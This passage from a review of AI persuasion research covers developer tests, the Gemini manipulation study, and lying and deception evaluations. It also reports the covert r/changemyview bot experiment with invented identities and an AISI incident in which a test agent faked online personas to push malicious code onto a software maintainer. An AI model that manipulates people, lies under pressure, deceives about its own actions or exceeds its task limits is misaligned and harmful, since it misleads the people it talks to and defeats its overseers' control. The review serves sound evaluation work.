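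Some evidence suggests that such listeners resemble real decision-makers. When the researchers fitted Grether's rule to historical verdicts, stronger models that followed the fitted rule matched the real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 per cent more often than models told to play a described character. But the persuaders were tested only on other models, so it is still unknown whether training against varied listeners makes an agent more persuasive with people.

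## Developers' tests and deployed systems

The evidence in this section comes from companies' tests of their models before release and from cases where agents tried to influence people who had never agreed to take part in a study. Some of the models are newer than those in the academic experiments. But this evidence seldom compares two agents that differ in only one respect, so it usually can't show which training method or design choice made an agent persuasive or deceptive. The main exception is a large study in which Google DeepMind gave the same model two different sets of instructions.

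### A codeword game

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. In the beta version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk on a scale from low to critical.

One of its persuasion tests, MakeMeSay, is a game between two models. The attacker receives a secret codeword and has to get the defender to say it, but can't use the word itself. If the codeword were "umbrella", the attacker might steer the conversation towards the weather. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. The game tests whether a model can covertly steer a conversation, but not whether it can change beliefs.

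xAI still uses this test. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games and the older Grok 4 won 13 per cent. The defender was Grok 3 Mini, running without its reasoning step. xAI doesn't give the number of games, so the difference could be chance. It concludes from the low score that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Grok 4.20 was one of the models in the contest with expert persuaders, where the models on average moved people's opinions further than champion debaters did. It may have done worse than the other models, but its score in a word game against a small model doesn't show whether it did.

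### OpenAI drops persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its list of tracked risks to three, dropping persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate persuasive ability, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI also said it prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards.

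The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from the framework's second list, which covers capabilities for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

The disagreement is partly about whether rules on use can replace measurement. A ban may stop a campaign from using ChatGPT to manipulate voters if OpenAI notices the campaign, but it can't show whether an update has made the model more persuasive. The British studies found a gap of 3.5 points between two releases of GPT-4o. To find such a gap itself, OpenAI would need a test with people, and MakeMeSay would probably not have been enough. A model can also flatter people without changing their opinions, so a persuasion test might have missed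 the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released nine days after revising the framework and then withdrew.

Fortune also reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This omission may matter less for persuasion than it seems to, because training models to imitate successful conversations added little when they already persuaded fairly well. It would matter more if someone fine-tuned a model with a stronger method.

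### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and the company calls the level exploratory. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still has a section on harmful manipulation.

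Google DeepMind's first published test against this level, described in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), used 610 people in the United Kingdom recruited through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a model that was trying to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics, while the other 189 read cards with common arguments on the topic. The models did better than the cards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the threshold.

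The comparison between the two models could have missed a sizeable difference. If each model talked with half of the 421 people, the margin of error on a difference between them would be about ten percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the report doesn't identify the change in training that caused this.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models in the contest with expert persuaders. A model could therefore be more persuasive than a champion debater and still fall below Google's threshold, which requires severe harm.

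### Two sets of instructions for Gemini

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended the test of Gemini 3 Pro to 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either reading one-sided cards or talking with Gemini for at least five turns.

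Gemini received one of two sets of instructions. The first gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and prohibited it from deceiving people or inventing information. The second required it to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

The table shows how many participants who started on the opposite side of 50 crossed to the promoted side, and how many of all participants agreed to give up or risk part of a bonus payment. The percentages come from the study's counts.

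| Subject and outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated to a related cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

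Gemini was clearly more persuasive than the cards on investments. It also changed more minds on policy, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. The cards were also one-sided, so these figures measure how much more persuasive Gemini was than a short one-sided text. They can't be compared with the persuasive effects in the British studies, where the control group discussed something unrelated. Some of Gemini's advantage may come from extra time and information, as in the British comparison of conversations and written messages.

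The last two columns are a better test of design, because the model is the same and only the instructions differ. On policy questions, another model found manipulative tactics in 8.8 per cent of Gemini's replies with the first instructions and 30.3 per cent with the second. Yet the share of people who changed sides rose by only about 3.5 points (95 per cent interval roughly −3 to 10), so the additional manipulation had little effect, and perhaps none. This fits the results from the hidden-role games and auctions, where agents that deceived more didn't win more.

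In the conversations about supplements, the instruction to manipulate raised the share who changed sides from 41 to 55 per cent, which seems to contradict this. But Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information it had been given, which would have made the conversation dull. Participants who talked to the goal-only version rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version and more than 4 for both versions in the other two subjects. The instruction to manipulate may have helped mainly by making Gemini a better conversation partner. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't show that such tactics caused the gain with supplements.

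They also tested whether particular tactics were associated with successful persuasion. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards Gemini's position, while people who encountered attacks on an out-group, or attempts to make them distrust their sources of information, were more likely to. The tactics were not assigned at random, so Gemini may have used appeals to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

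The counts of manipulative tactics are rough. The model that did the counting agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples, but with other human judges on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. When another model played the participant, Gemini used manipulative tactics at least twice as often as with people, in 22.3 per cent of its replies with the first instructions and 64.5 per cent with the second. When told only to help the simulated user decide, it used them in 1.9 per cent. Giving Gemini a side to argue for was apparently enough to make it manipulate more, even though its instructions banned deception.

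Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. However, their comparison pools people who were given different versions of the test, so it shows that people in India responded differently overall but not whether Gemini's advantage was larger or smaller there. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's announcement of the study, that behaviour in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

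### Willingness to persuade and to lie

A model's influence on people also depends on which requests it accepts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether models try to persuade when asked to promote something harmful. In August 2025, even the model that did so least often tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. The newer models GPT-5.1, from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, almost never tried, but Gemini 3 Pro, also newer, accepted nearly every request, including requests to promote mass murder.

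The test counts attempts to persuade and has no human listeners, so it doesn't conflict with Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro is below the manipulation threshold. Together, the results suggest that the model will argue for almost anything but is no better at persuading people than its predecessor, though the test of persuasiveness was fairly small. Developers could presumably use safety training to change what the model will argue for without changing how persuasive it is.

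Tests of lying usually have no human listeners either. xAI used a modified version of MASK, a set of questions that pressure a model to lie. The tester records the model's answer under pressure, asks separately for its belief, and counts a lie when the two conflict. Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent of cases and Grok 4.20 in 27 per cent.

During training, xAI had another model judge harmful behaviour such as deception and lowered the reward when it occurred. This penalty could explain the improvement, but xAI reports no results for a version trained without it. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may lie less because it follows instructions better. This is puzzling, because one would expect a more obedient model to give in to pressure more often. Better obedience did have that effect in another xAI test, where Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of cases when the instructions encouraged misuse, up from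 16 per cent for Grok 4.

Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. In some tests, they checked whether it would deceive a user or developer about its own actions. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding detection.

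### The experiment on r/changemyview

People who join an online study know they are being studied, and usually know they may be talking to a machine. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich instead posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview without telling its users. On this Reddit forum, people publicly mark the replies that changed their view. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that the researchers used dozens of accounts and that a person checked each comment for harmful or unethical content before it was posted.

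The bots nevertheless used invented identities in their comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Checking factual claims about the world would miss this sort of deception, because the false belief is about the speaker.

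The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and called it psychological manipulation. They accepted other kinds of research, such as an OpenAI experiment that used a downloaded archive of the forum. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

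The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the study's benefits outweighed its risks because it could show how dangerous persuasive AI might be. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but the lead researcher received a warning.

The results are unpublished, so any claim about how well the bots persuaded people is weakly supported. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how the bots chose which posts to answer and how often human comments on the same posts succeeded. Some posters are nearly ready to change their minds, and a bot that answered more of them would look more persuasive.

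Even a reliable success rate wouldn't show why the comments worked. A comment by a supposed trauma counsellor might persuade people because of its argument or because of the experience its author claims. To separate these effects, researchers would have to add the invented identity to a random subset of comments. They could run such a test with volunteers and tell them the truth afterwards, as Costello and colleagues did in their study of conspiracy theories.

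### Volume and success

The Reddit experiment also shows that the amount of material an operation produces is a poor measure of its influence, because other users may not see all of it. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, so other users could no longer see what those accounts posted.

In propaganda, election campaigns and fraud, a count of accounts, posts or calls measures how much an operation used a model, but measuring persuasion takes a control group. Money lost to a fraud is a real outcome, but investigators can't tell how much the model added unless they can estimate how much the same criminals would have stolen with messages they wrote themselves. In Google's large study, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini as a conversation partner and left out its use for writing material that others would spread.

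### A test agent and a software maintainer

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that some agents it was testing had tried to deceive real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

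Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It apparently did so because deception was one way to complete a difficult task. The incident is evidence against the agent's persuasiveness, though, since it did not persuade the maintainer. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful.

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By AISI's figures, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These figures do not reliably show a difference between the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

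The cause of the behaviour is also unclear. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so ordinary users don't have these models in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, but agents also broke the limits in runs with correct prompts. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional.

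The instructions didn't forbid deceiving people, because AISI hadn't thought a ban necessary for models with safety training. Repeating the challenge on a closed network, with and without the ban, would show whether an instruction is enough to prevent the behaviour.
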